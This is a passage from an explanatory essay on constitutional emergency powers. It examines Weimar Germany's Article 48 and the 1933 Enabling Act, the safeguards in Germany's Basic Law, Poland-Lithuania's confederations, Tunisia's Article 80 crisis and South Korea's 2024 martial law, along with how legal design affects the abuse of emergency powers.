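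The Court limited only what the president may do in an emergency. It did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency, or make it easier for Congress to end one. Kurtzleben (2026) reports in *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat* that by July the administration was using other legal routes to impose tariffs. But the other tariff laws that Roberts listed are more restrictive. One caps the tariff at 15% and limits it to 150 days, and others require an investigation first. Chachko suggests that where such a specific law exists, judges should generally presume that the president must follow it instead of relying on a broad emergency statute.

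A more direct solution would be to have emergencies end by default unless Congress approves them. The *Article One Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted in June, would do this and restrict new declarations if approval failed. Either house could then end an emergency by declining to approve it. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to begin imposing such limits. The bill would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a president could use the veto to preserve the current default as well as existing emergencies.

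### Changing the constitution during an emergency

Limits on emergency powers are only as strong as the rules for changing them. Ackerman expected the United States to adopt his plan as a statute, which a later Congress could repeal by ordinary majority if the president agreed. Limits in a constitution are harder to remove, but a frightened country may still produce the large majorities needed to amend it.

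Many constitutions therefore forbid amendments during an emergency. Spain's bars anyone from starting one in wartime or during a state of emergency. Albert and Roznai, asking whether such bans are wise, imagine that President Bush had proposed an amendment after 11 September to reduce legal protections for people suspected of planning attacks. It might well have passed, although the US constitution is exceptionally hard to amend. A ban would have postponed the decision until people were calmer. It would also bar a government acting in bad faith from using a crisis to remove, say, its own term limit. The Weimar Republic had no such ban, and its parliament changed the constitution in March 1933 while an emergency decree was in force.

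The argument against a ban is that the existing constitution may be part of the problem. If an attack killed most of a legislature and the constitution had no quick way to replace them, the survivors might need to amend it to govern lawfully. A ban would leave them with Machiavelli's choice between breaking the law and perishing. Constitution writers can reduce this risk by planning for likely failures. Germany's constitution, for instance, lets a small joint committee act if parliament cannot meet.

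A ban on constitutional amendments during an emergency can also block changes unrelated to the crisis. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments while the federal government is intervening in a state. In February 2018 President Michel Temer put the army in charge of public security in Rio de Janeiro, which prevented Congress from voting on his pension reform, a constitutional amendment. The reform probably lacked the votes anyway. But a president who feared an amendment, such as one shortening the presidential term, could declare an emergency to stop it. A ban is therefore safer where the president cannot start or prolong an emergency alone.

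A ban on constitutional amendments also does not cover ordinary laws. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then extended it for about two years. Johnson describes how, just before it expired in 2017, Parliament made several of the emergency powers permanent, including powers to restrict people's movements and close places of worship. The police kept these powers under ordinary law, so Parliament did not need to amend the constitution.

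## Article 48 and the fall of the Weimar Republic

Germany became a democracy after its defeat in the First World War and remained one until 1933. Historians call this state the Weimar Republic, after the town where an elected assembly wrote its constitution in 1919. Voters elected a parliament, called the Reichstag, and a president, who appointed a chancellor to lead the government. Article 48 of the constitution gave the president an emergency override. Presidents first used it against uprisings and later to pass budgets that parliament had rejected. In 1933 Adolf Hitler's government used it against opponents, shortly before the Reichstag voted to give the government almost unlimited power.

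### What the president could do

The text appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*. Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public order and security when they were "seriously disturbed or endangered," if need be with the army. He could also temporarily suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, peaceful assembly, freedom of association, and property. A separate paragraph let him send troops against a German state that failed in its legal duties.

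The chancellor or a minister had to countersign every decree the president issued, and the president had to inform the Reichstag without delay. The Reichstag could then annul the measures by a simple majority. On paper, this was a stronger check than the two-thirds vote that the US Congress in effect needs to end a national emergency.

The countersignature resembled two-person control, but the chancellor was not independent of the president, who could dismiss him at any time. The Reichstag could also force a chancellor out by a vote of no confidence, but the president then chose the next one.

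A worse weakness in the Reichstag's power to annul decrees was that the president could dissolve the Reichstag under Article 25. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had up to 30 more days to meet. A president whose decree had been annulled could therefore dissolve the Reichstag, issue the decree again, and govern for up to three months with no Reichstag sitting to annul his decrees. Article 25 allowed only one dissolution for the same reason, but this limit achieved little because every new decree could supply a new reason.

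Article 48 called for a later law to set out the details of its use, but the Reichstag never passed one. In *El concepto de democracia de la Constitución de Weimar*, Lübbe-Wolff argues that such a law could have stopped presidents from using decrees as a general substitute for legislation. The courts did not impose this limit either, because they let the president judge which measures were necessary.

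Hugo Preuß, the lawyer who drafted the constitution, originally wanted to require the Reichstag's approval for emergency measures. The assembly instead gave the Reichstag only the power to annul them. One argument for this was that a parliament full of extremists might refuse to approve measures that the republic needed to survive. But it also meant that a decree stayed in force if the Reichstag could not agree, whereas under Preuß's draft it would have failed.

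### Ebert's emergencies

The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, often used emergency powers during his time in office from 1919 to 1925. Historians' counts of his decrees differ. Lübbe-Wolff gives 113 for his whole presidency, while Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, gives 136 for 1919 to 1923 alone. Stibbe (2024), in *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar’s Early Years*, gives 120 for the same five years, including some issued under a provisional law that preceded Article 48.

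Ebert faced real dangers, including communist uprisings, right-wing coup attempts and the collapse of the currency. But Article 48 was useless when the people who had to carry out his orders refused. When rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, the army would not defend the government, and a general strike defeated the coup. The following month, ministers agreed that civilians rather than generals should normally hold emergency powers.

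Ebert made an exception in September 1923, when he declared a military emergency across the country. Prices were doubling every few days, and Bavaria had given emergency powers to a right-wing strongman. Under the national emergency, the army deposed left-wing governments in Saxony and Thuringia but left Bavaria's government alone, and the Social Democrats resigned from the national cabinet in protest. After Hitler's failed coup in Munich that November, the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, held executive power throughout Germany. That power ended at his request in February 1924.

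The Reichstag instead dealt with much of the economic crisis by passing two Enabling Acts, in October and December 1923, which let the cabinet make laws by decree. Both needed a two-thirds majority, had an end date, and could be repealed by the Reichstag at any time. The first lapsed within three weeks, when the Social Democrats left the cabinet. The second barred any departure from the constitution and required the cabinet to consult a committee of 15 deputies before issuing a decree. Cabinets issued 45 decrees under the first act and 68 under the second, one of which suspended the eight-hour working day.

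Stibbe argues that these acts strengthened parliament, because deputies set the terms and could take the power back. A president using Article 48 needed no prior consent and could dissolve a Reichstag that objected. Ebert dissolved it in March 1924, while deputies were debating whether to demand the repeal of emergency decrees. He was defending the republic, but he also gave later presidents a precedent for combining decrees with dissolution.

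### The budget of July 1930

Ebert died in 1925, and voters replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg, a field marshal and monarchist. Hindenburg made little use of Article 48 at first. In March 1930, with the Depression under way, the five-party governing coalition fell apart over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor, although Brüning had no majority in the Reichstag.

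Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930* gives the votes on Brüning's plan to cover the deficit, partly by raising taxes:

1. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193.
2. Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree under Article 48.
3. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221.
4. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and later that month issued the measures again in altered form.

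If eight deputies had switched sides on 18 July, the decree would have survived and the Reichstag could have continued until 1932. Instead, Germany held an election on 14 September, during an economic crisis. The Nazis, who had won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, won 18.3%, according to Weitz's *Weimar Germany and the Fragility of Democracy* (2024). The new Reichstag first met in October, 87 days after the dissolution.

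Brüning's override got the budget through, but it led to an election that made the deadlock worse. The old Reichstag had been hard to manage, but it still had a majority for democratic government, with the five parties of the former coalition holding about 300 of its 491 seats. After the election they held 280 of 577, slightly less than half.

The Reichstag could still annul decrees, but its members were now afraid to do so. The Social Democrats had led the opposition in July, but according to Arbeitskreis für Landeskunde/Landesgeschichte's *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik*, a teaching sheet, they stopped trying to force annulments after the election. On 6 December 1930 they voted against repealing a new set of austerity decrees because, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* explains, repeal could have led to another dissolution. They had reason to expect further Nazi gains in a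 new election. The possibility that Hindenburg would dissolve the Reichstag again was enough to protect Brüning's decrees.

Decrees then replaced laws. The counts that German histories usually give are:

| Year | Emergency decrees | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 5 | 98 | 94 |
| 1931 | 44 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 66 | 5 | 13 |

Totals for the number of decrees vary. *Article 48*, an encyclopedia entry from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, gives 60 for 1932. The number of decrees is also a poor measure of their reach, since a single one could change taxes, wages and welfare at once. But whichever total is used, the Reichstag had almost stopped making law by 1932.

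Brüning had governed without a Reichstag majority only by depending on Hindenburg, who could withdraw his support at any time and did so at the end of May 1932. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, was a conservative with almost no support in parliament. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag for him within days.

### The removal of Prussia's government

Prussia, the largest German state, had about three-fifths of the country's population and a large police force. A coalition led by Social Democrats had governed it for most of the republic's life. The coalition lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker government because no other majority could agree on a replacement.

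In June, Papen's government lifted a ban on the Nazis' paramilitary force, the SA. Street fighting increased, and on 17 July a Nazi march through Altona, then a Prussian town, ended with 18 people dead. Three days later Papen used a decree that Hindenburg had already signed to dismiss Prussia's ministers and take charge of the state as commissioner. He blamed Prussia for failing to keep order. The danger was real, but his government had helped cause it by lifting the SA ban.

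Prussia's ministers challenged the takeover in court rather than resisting by force. Carl Schmitt was among the lawyers who defended it before the State Court, which heard disputes between the national government and the states. On 25 October the court ruled that Prussia had not broken its duties to the national government, so Papen could not rely on the paragraph about disobedient states. But it accepted that public order had been in danger, which allowed him to keep control of Prussia's police and administration. The dismissed ministers kept little except the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of state governments.

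The judges may have hoped that both sides could accept their ruling. Lübbe-Wolff thinks the court brought about its own downfall, because the ruling later helped the Nazis take over the other states. The takeover of Prussia also gave whoever became chancellor access to its police.

### A vote of 512 that changed nothing

In the election of 31 July 1932, the Nazis won 37.4% of the vote, their best result in a free election. The Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so no coalition of democratic parties could have a majority.

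When the Reichstag met on 12 September, the Communists moved to repeal Papen's latest economic decrees and bring down his government. Papen had an order dissolving the Reichstag, but he was slow to produce it. The Reichstag's president, the Nazi Hermann Göring, began the vote and ignored Papen's attempts to speak, so Papen laid the order on Göring's desk. The deputies kept voting. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1932* reports that 512 of the 560 who voted supported the Communist motion.

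That was 91%, in a parliament that needed only a simple majority. The vote had no legal effect, because the dissolution order had reached Göring before voting was complete. The stated reason for the order was the "danger" that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of Hindenburg's decree of 4 September. In 1930 Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag only after it annulled a decree, but this time he did so to prevent an annulment.

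The Nazis' share of the vote fell to 33.1% at the next election, in November. Papen lost the chancellorship soon afterwards, and so did his successor. On 30 January 1933 Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, after Papen and others close to the president had persuaded him that conservatives in the cabinet could control Hitler.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hitler led a coalition of Nazis and conservatives that had no majority. Morsey's collection of documents includes the minutes of the coalition's first cabinet meeting, held that afternoon. Hitler mentioned the possibility of banning the Communist Party and cancelling its seats, which would give the government a majority of the remaining seats. He feared that a ban would provoke a general strike, and thought a new election might produce a majority instead. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag two days later.

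Göring was able to take over Prussia's interior ministry because the national government had controlled the state since July. In February he enrolled about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, mostly from the SA and other nationalist paramilitary groups, so men who had been fighting the Nazis' opponents in the street could now arrest them.

On the night of 27 February, fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building. Police caught a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. Historians still argue whether he acted alone, but the government immediately announced that a communist uprising had begun. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven rights "until further notice." Police could hold people indefinitely without charge, search their homes and close their newspapers. The decree also let the national government take over the powers of any state that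 failed to restore order.

The Reichstag Fire Decree had no end date, and no Reichstag was sitting to annul it. It stayed in force until 1945. Morsey calls it the real basic law of the Nazi state, since it made the state of emergency permanent. Hindenburg issued 20 emergency decrees, including this one, in the less than eight weeks between Hitler's appointment and the vote on the Enabling Act.

The police arrested thousands of Communists, including many of the party's deputies, but the government did not ban the party. Communists won 81 of the 647 seats in the election of 5 March, but the government prevented them from taking their seats. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote, and together with their conservative partners they had 340 seats, a majority but well short of two-thirds.

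### How the Enabling Act got two-thirds

Hitler wanted a law that would let the cabinet legislate without the Reichstag, even in ways that departed from the constitution. Such a law had to pass through the ordinary procedure for constitutional change under Article 76, which required two-thirds of all deputies to be present and two-thirds of those present to agree.

The Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933 in an opera house, with SA men in the corridors and around the building. None of the 81 Communists could attend. The police had arrested 26 of the 120 Social Democrats or driven them into exile, and the other 94 all voted against the act. Every other party voted for it, including the 72 Centre Party deputies who were present, and it passed by 444 votes to 94.

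The emergency decrees had not lowered the two-thirds threshold, but they had changed who was there to be counted. The difference appears if the Centre Party's votes are taken away from the total:

| | Deputies voting | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Votes in favour without the Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | 372 |
| If all missing deputies had voted against | 647 | 432 | 444 | 372 |

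In a full Reichstag, the Centre Party could have blocked the Enabling Act by voting against it with the left. But 109 deputies were missing, nearly all of them Communists or Social Democrats, so the Centre would also have needed the 19 votes of its Bavarian sister party. If both parties had voted no, the act would have received 353 votes, six short of the two-thirds it needed.

The other way to block the law was to boycott the vote. If the Centre and the Social Democrats had both stayed away, only 372 deputies would have been present, and the constitution required 432. The governing parties anticipated this and changed the Reichstag's rules of procedure before the vote so that absent deputies could count as present, which took only a simple majority. They did not need the change, because enough deputies came.

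The table also shows that the law would have passed even with every deputy present, if each party had voted as it did. The Centre's decision was therefore crucial in one sense, though the party probably could not know how many Social Democrats would be able to attend. Hitler had promised the Centre's leaders that he would respect the churches, the courts and the president's powers. Morsey's documents show that these promises impressed the party's deputies, but that they understood how much they were giving away. They were also deciding under a decree that allowed the police to arrest any of them, and nobody can separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the promises.

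The Reichsrat also had to approve the law by two-thirds, and did so the same evening without opposition. Many of the state governments that could have objected had already been replaced. In February, Hindenburg had transferred Prussia's remaining powers to Papen despite the State Court's ruling, and in the first half of March the government had used the Fire Decree to install its own commissioners in states that the Nazis did not already control.

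Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda chief, wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of Germany under the constitution too. The claim to legality gave civil servants, judges and officers a reason to keep obeying.

The Enabling Act was due to expire on 1 April 1937, but a Reichstag controlled by the Nazis, who had outlawed every other party by July 1933, renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by his own decree in 1943.

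### Was Article 48 to blame?

Some historians think Article 48 led to dictatorship. Stibbe cites George Mosse, who thought it damaged democracy by putting the authority of the state above parliamentary rule. Lübbe-Wolff argues more specifically that it weakened parties' incentive to compromise. Parties that need a majority to get anything done have to compromise with one another. If a president can govern without them, they can refuse an unpopular compromise and let him take the blame, and those that like his policies have even less reason to bargain.

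The opposing view is that Article 48 was mainly a symptom of parliamentary breakdown. The coalition broke up in 1930 before Brüning issued any decree, and by the second half of 1932 the extremist parties had enough seats to block any majority. Without Article 48, Germany would have had no budget in the middle of a depression, and perhaps a coup.

This is persuasive for late 1932 but much less so for July 1930, when a majority was still possible and the Social Democrats might have accepted a different budget. Brüning did not have to find a majority because he had the president's signature. Weitz adds that Brüning wanted to use the economic crisis to overthrow Weimar democracy, so the deadlock was partly a choice. Weitz argues that the old conservative elites and the Nazis destroyed the republic together, and that the emergency decrees were one of the means they used.

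The third view starts from 1923, when emergency powers helped a democratic government survive inflation, separatism and attempted revolution. USHMM stresses that Ebert gave his powers back after a short period each time, which is broadly true, although the city of Leipzig had spent most of a year under a state of siege. But this defends Ebert more than Article 48, because the same text that allowed him to restore parliamentary government allowed Hindenburg to replace it, and only the president had changed.

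In 1923, the government handled much of the economic crisis through Enabling Acts passed with parliament's consent, so that year does not prove that a president needed so much power. But parliament's consent is not a sufficient safeguard, because Hitler's 1933 law was also an Enabling Act. The 1923 acts left the Reichstag able to supervise the cabinet and repeal the law, while the 1933 act let the cabinet change almost any rule that might have restrained it and was passed by a parliament whose members could be arrested.

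Article 48 also had no direct role in the most important decision, because Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor under his ordinary power of appointment. Lübbe-Wolff concludes that the main reasons for the republic's failure lay outside the constitution, and this seems right, given the Depression and the hostility of so many judges, officers and landowners. Yet nearly three years of rule by decree had made it normal for a chancellor to govern without a majority. Within a month of the appointment, Article 48 gave Hitler the means to jail his opponents, while officials could tell themselves that they were following the law.

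### What the Basic Law changed

The politicians who wrote West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, had lived through these events, and some had voted on the Enabling Act. They broke up the combination of powers that Hindenburg had held. The president no longer commands the army or issues emergency decrees, and voters do not elect him directly. The parliament, the Bundestag, elects the chancellor.

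Under the Basic Law, the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of its members, a procedure called the constructive vote of no confidence. The 512 deputies who voted against Papen in September 1932 included Nazis and Communists, who would never have agreed on a successor. The Basic Law prevents such a majority from leaving the country without a government. In 1982 the Bundestag used the procedure to replace Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl.

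The rule would not have saved Weimar by itself. If the president had still chosen the chancellor, the rule would have kept Papen in office against the wishes of nine-tenths of the Reichstag. It works because a chancellor must first win election with a majority or, if nobody can get one, with more votes than any rival.

Dissolving the Bundestag is also much harder. The president can do so only if the Bundestag fails to elect a chancellor by a majority, or if a chancellor asks for a vote of confidence, loses it and requests an election. In the second case, the Bundestag can prevent the dissolution by electing another chancellor first.

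The Basic Law still has a route out of deadlock. If a chancellor loses a vote of confidence but stays in office without an election, the government can ask the president to declare a "legislative emergency." Bills that the Bundestag has rejected can then become law with the approval of the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments. Brüning could have used this procedure to pass his budget lawfully, but unlike Article 48, it would have required another elected institution to agree. It would also have expired after six months, and he could not have used it again. The procedure cannot change or suspend the Basic Law, and no government used it in the first 75 years.

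Amendments to Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, now need two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, not just of those present, and two-thirds of the Bundesrat's votes. Arresting opponents no longer helps to pass an amendment, because an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Under this rule, the Enabling Act would have needed 432 votes in March 1933, however many deputies were missing. The Centre Party could have blocked it alone, but the act received 444 votes and would still have passed. The Basic Law therefore also protects some principles from amendment by any majority, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states, and lets a constitutional court strike down amendments that violate them.

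The 1949 Basic Law had few rules for war or insurrection, partly because the Western Allies kept emergency powers of their own in West Germany. In May 1968 a coalition of the two largest parties added detailed ones. Students and trade unions protested in large numbers, many of them with Article 48 in mind. The Bundestag passed the amendments by 384 votes to 100.

The strongest powers apply in a "state of defence," when an armed attack on the country has begun or is imminent. The government must request this status, and the Bundestag must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including at least half of all members, with the Bundesrat's consent. Ending it takes only a simple majority in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat's consent. An emergency is therefore harder to start than to end, the reverse of the United States.

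While a state of defence lasts, nobody can dissolve the Bundestag. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a joint committee acts in its place. The committee may pass laws but may not amend the Basic Law, and the Bundestag can later repeal those laws. The government also may not impair the work of the constitutional court. Unlike Article 48, these limits protect the people and institutions that can end the emergency.

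The amendments also cover cases like Prussia's. If a state cannot or will not fight a danger to the democratic order, the national government can take command of the state's police, but must give up that command whenever the Bundesrat demands it. If the police are not enough, the government can send soldiers against armed insurgents, but must withdraw them if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it.

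Stibbe sees the 1968 rules as closer to the Enabling Acts of 1923 than to Article 48, because they make parliament the source of emergency power. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so the rules remain untested. They also rely heavily on the constitutional court, and for decades a simple majority could change much of the court's structure through ordinary law. In December 2024 the Bundestag and Bundesrat wrote the number of judges, their 12-year terms and the binding force of their rulings into the Basic Law, so changing any of these now takes a two-thirds vote in both bodies.

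## What happened when other countries used emergency routes

Germany has never declared a state of defence, but other countries have used their emergency overrides in real crises. In Poland-Lithuania, anyone with enough armed support could start an override. Tunisia's president was supposed to answer to a constitutional court, but nobody had managed to set one up. In South Korea, a simple majority of the legislature could end martial law, and did so within hours. The three countries also differed in many other ways, so comparing them can't cleanly isolate the effect of these rules.

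### Poland-Lithuania's way round the veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state in eastern Europe with an elected king, required unanimous approval in its parliament, the Sejm. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy could end the session and void every law it had passed by calling out "I do not allow." Nobles valued this right, the liberum veto, as a sign of their equality and a protection against the king.

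Suppose a Sejm has 180 deputies, roughly the number in the mid-eighteenth century, and each has a 1% chance of using the veto. The chance that nobody uses it is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 16%. The real record was worse, with only one Sejm passing any laws in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Foreign rulers who wanted a weak neighbour needed to bribe only one deputy.

Nobles could get round the veto by forming a confederation. They signed an act that stated their aims, chose a marshal to lead them, usually raised troops, and claimed to act for the state until they had achieved those aims. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority, so no deputy could veto its decisions. The founders decided whether there was an emergency, and neither the king nor a court had to agree.

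A confederation made it possible to pass good laws, but it also removed a protection against bad ones. Under the veto, a foreign power could block any reform by bribing one deputy, but it could not pass a law of its own if one honest deputy objected. A confederation decided by majority vote, so a foreign power that controlled 91 of the 180 deputies could pass whatever law it wanted.

Within three years, Russia used confederations first to help pass reforms and then to stop them. In 1764, with Russian troops in the country, the Czartoryski family used a confederated Sejm to pass modest reforms. In 1767 the Russian ambassador, Nicholas Repnin, organised another confederation against them, and about 74,000 nobles declared their support for it. The Sejm that followed entrenched the veto in laws that Russia guaranteed.

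In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take nearly a third of the Commonwealth's territory, and they wanted the Sejm to consent. At least one deputy, Tadeusz Rejtan, would certainly have vetoed the treaties. But deputies led by Adam Poniński, whom the three powers were paying, formed a confederation just before the Sejm opened in April 1773, so Rejtan could only protest. He threw himself down in a doorway to stop the others from leaving. With foreign troops in Warsaw, the Sejm approved the loss of the territory that September.

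Reformers used the same device in October 1788, while Russia was busy fighting the Ottoman Empire. Their confederated Sejm sat for almost four years instead of the usual six weeks. It voted to enlarge the army, taxed the nobles' land and abolished a governing council through which Russia had exerted influence. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a new constitution. The reformers too took advantage of absences, bringing the vote forward by two days, when many opponents had not yet returned from the Easter break.

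The 1791 constitution abolished the liberum veto and banned confederations. Doing both made sense, since a parliament that routinely decides by majority has much less need of an emergency route to majority voting.

The ban lasted a year. In 1792 nobles who opposed the constitution drew up an act of confederation in St Petersburg and proclaimed it at Targowica, a town near the Russian border. About 100,000 Russian soldiers invaded in their support. The king joined the confederation in July, and its leaders undid the reforms. Russia and Prussia took more territory in 1793. A Sejm surrounded by Russian troops approved this too, after the marshal counted the deputies' silence as consent. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what remained.

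Many historians blame the veto for the Commonwealth's decline, because it prevented the state from raising taxes and an army. Ending the veto earlier might have helped, or might only have brought an earlier invasion. But an override that anyone can declare, for any purpose, favours whoever is strongest. The confederation's rules hardly changed between 1773 and 1792, yet it was used for partition, then for reform, then to destroy that reform, depending on who had enough votes and soldiers at the time.

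### Tunisia's missing court

The drafters of Tunisia's 2014 constitution took much more care. They wrote it after a revolution had removed a dictator, and they put several limits on emergency power into Article 80:

- The president could take exceptional measures only if an imminent danger threatened the country and stopped the state from working normally.
- The president had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament first.
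- Parliament had to remain in continuous session, and the president could not dissolve it.
- After 30 days, the speaker or any 30 members could ask the Constitutional Court whether the emergency still existed, and the court had 15 days to rule.

A president who declared a false emergency could therefore expect a ruling after about 45 days. But Tunisia still had no Constitutional Court in July 2021, although the constitution had required one within a year of the 2014 parliamentary election.

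The court was to have 12 judges. Parliament would elect four, and a council of judges and the president would appoint four each. Each of parliament's choices needed two-thirds of its members, or 145 votes out of 217, so that no party could fill the court with supporters. By 2021 the parties had agreed on only one. The law made the council and the president wait until parliament had finished, so a deadlock over three seats kept all 12 judges from taking office.

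In spring 2021 parliament voted to lower the threshold to 131 and let the three bodies appoint judges in any order. President Kais Saied refused to sign the bill, arguing that the constitutional deadline had passed years earlier. His refusal helped prevent the creation of the court that would have judged his use of Article 80.

Tunisia was in a serious crisis. Its Covid death rate was among the highest in the world, the economy was shrinking, and the largest party held only 52 of the 217 seats in parliament. On 25 July, after a day of protests, Saied invoked Article 80, dismissed the prime minister, suspended parliament for 30 days and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. Large crowds celebrated. Soldiers stopped the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, at the gates of parliament. Suspending parliament broke Article 80's requirement that it stay in continuous session, although Saied's defenders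 said that he had not dissolved it.

When the 30 days ended, Saied extended the suspension indefinitely. In September he gave himself the power to legislate by decree and set aside most of the constitution. In March 2022, 116 members of parliament, a majority, met online and voted to cancel his measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. He also replaced the judges' council and dismissed 57 judges. In July 2022 voters approved a new constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency, on an official turnout of about 30%.

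A working court might not have stopped Saied. It could not have ruled for the first month, four of its judges would have been presidential appointees, and he had the support of the army, the police and much of the public. But without a court, army officers and civil servants who doubted he was acting lawfully had no ruling to point to. Each had to decide alone what Article 80 meant, and it is much harder to defy a popular president based on a personal interpretation of the law than to obey a court ruling.

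The two-thirds threshold for choosing judges was meant to prevent capture of the court, but it allowed a deadlock that removed the court's protection altogether. A constitution can avoid this by naming substitutes, such as the most senior existing judges, to hear emergency cases until the parties agree on permanent judges. It could also forbid emergency powers until the reviewing court exists. This would give the president a reason to help create the court, but it would leave the country without those powers if a real attack came first.

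### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must tell the legislature, the National Assembly, without delay, and must end martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. Unlike Hindenburg in Weimar Germany, the president cannot dissolve the legislature.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The country was not at war. Yoon accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state, partly by repeatedly impeaching officials. A military order soon banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, although the constitution does not allow martial law to suspend the legislature.

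Soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly. Yoon ordered troops to drag lawmakers out, according to Won's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (2025). JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025) reports that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast himself live as he jumped a fence to get in. Parliamentary staff barricaded doors against soldiers who had broken in through windows. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The troops began to withdraw, and the Cabinet formally lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

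The threshold mattered, as a comparison with stricter rules shows:

| Votes required to end martial law | Number | Result with 190 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members, the actual rule | 151 | Passes with 39 to spare |
| 60% of all members | 180 | Passes with 10 to spare |
| Two-thirds of all members | 200 | Fails by 10 |

Impeaching Yoon did require a two-thirds vote, and that took much longer. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. The second, a week later, passed with 204 votes. If ending martial law had also required two-thirds, soldiers might have controlled the building for days while the opposition looked for votes.

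Even so, the rule was weak because martial law would have continued unless the Assembly voted to end it. Keeping 40 of those 190 members out of the chamber would have been enough to stop that vote from passing. If martial law had instead ended after, say, 24 hours unless the Assembly approved it, Yoon would have needed to get his supporters into the chamber, and blocking the doors would have worked against him.

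The check required before the declaration failed. The president must first let the Cabinet deliberate, but he appoints its members and they cannot veto his decision. According to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Yoon called 11 of them to his office, and several later testified that he simply told them his decision. The High Court found that he had either failed to invite nine others or notified them too late.

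South Korea also came closer to Tunisia's problem than the speed of the vote suggests. When the Assembly impeached Yoon, the Constitutional Court had only six of its nine judges, and removing a president takes six votes, so one dissenting judge could have returned him to office. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, then acting president, refused to fill the vacancies, and the Assembly impeached him too. Han's replacement appointed two judges, and in April 2025 all eight voted to remove Yoon.

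Yoon's criminal cases are still moving through the courts. The main outcomes by 4 December 2026 were:

| Charge | Latest outcome |
|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, under appeal |
| Violating Cabinet members' rights, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years in prison, final since July 2026 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 23 years in prison, reduced from 30 on appeal |

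In the insurrection case, the trial court found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Prosecutors want the death penalty. *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (Yoon Min-sik, 2026) gives the date of the appeal ruling as 26 January 2027. The former president still maintains he acted within his constitutional rights to warn the public of a crisis.

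The Supreme Court has already treated the declaration as an insurrection in a related case. On 19 November 2026 it held that Han took part in the insurrection when he pressed Cabinet members to sign the decree and discussed blockading the Assembly. It ordered a retrial because it did not think his conduct before the declaration was a crime (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026).

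The appeals court in the drone case found that Yoon had approved flights into North Korea to provoke a response that could justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). He later declared martial law without a North Korean attack. Requiring a military threat before a president can use emergency powers is a weak limit, because a president who commands the army can provoke one.

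Good rules were only part of the reason that martial law failed in South Korea. Crowds gathered quickly, staff delayed the soldiers, and some soldiers seem to have been reluctant to obey. But the constitution gave all these people a specific goal, which was to get 151 members into one room and keep them there long enough to vote. A majority of Tunisia's members of parliament also voted against their president, but they did so online and eight months late, and they had no court to enforce the result.

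### Do emergencies make democracies erode?

Democracy survived in South Korea but not in Tunisia. A broader study, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the difference probably comes from changes in how Lührmann and Rooney coded or modelled the data. Neither figure should be taken as exact.

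Lührmann and Rooney define erosion as a decline in a country's democratic attributes. V-Dem, the research institute where Lührmann worked, tracks these attributes by asking experts to rate, for example, how fair elections are and how free the press is, then combining the ratings into scores. Lührmann and Rooney compared how often democracies declined with and without a state of emergency in force.

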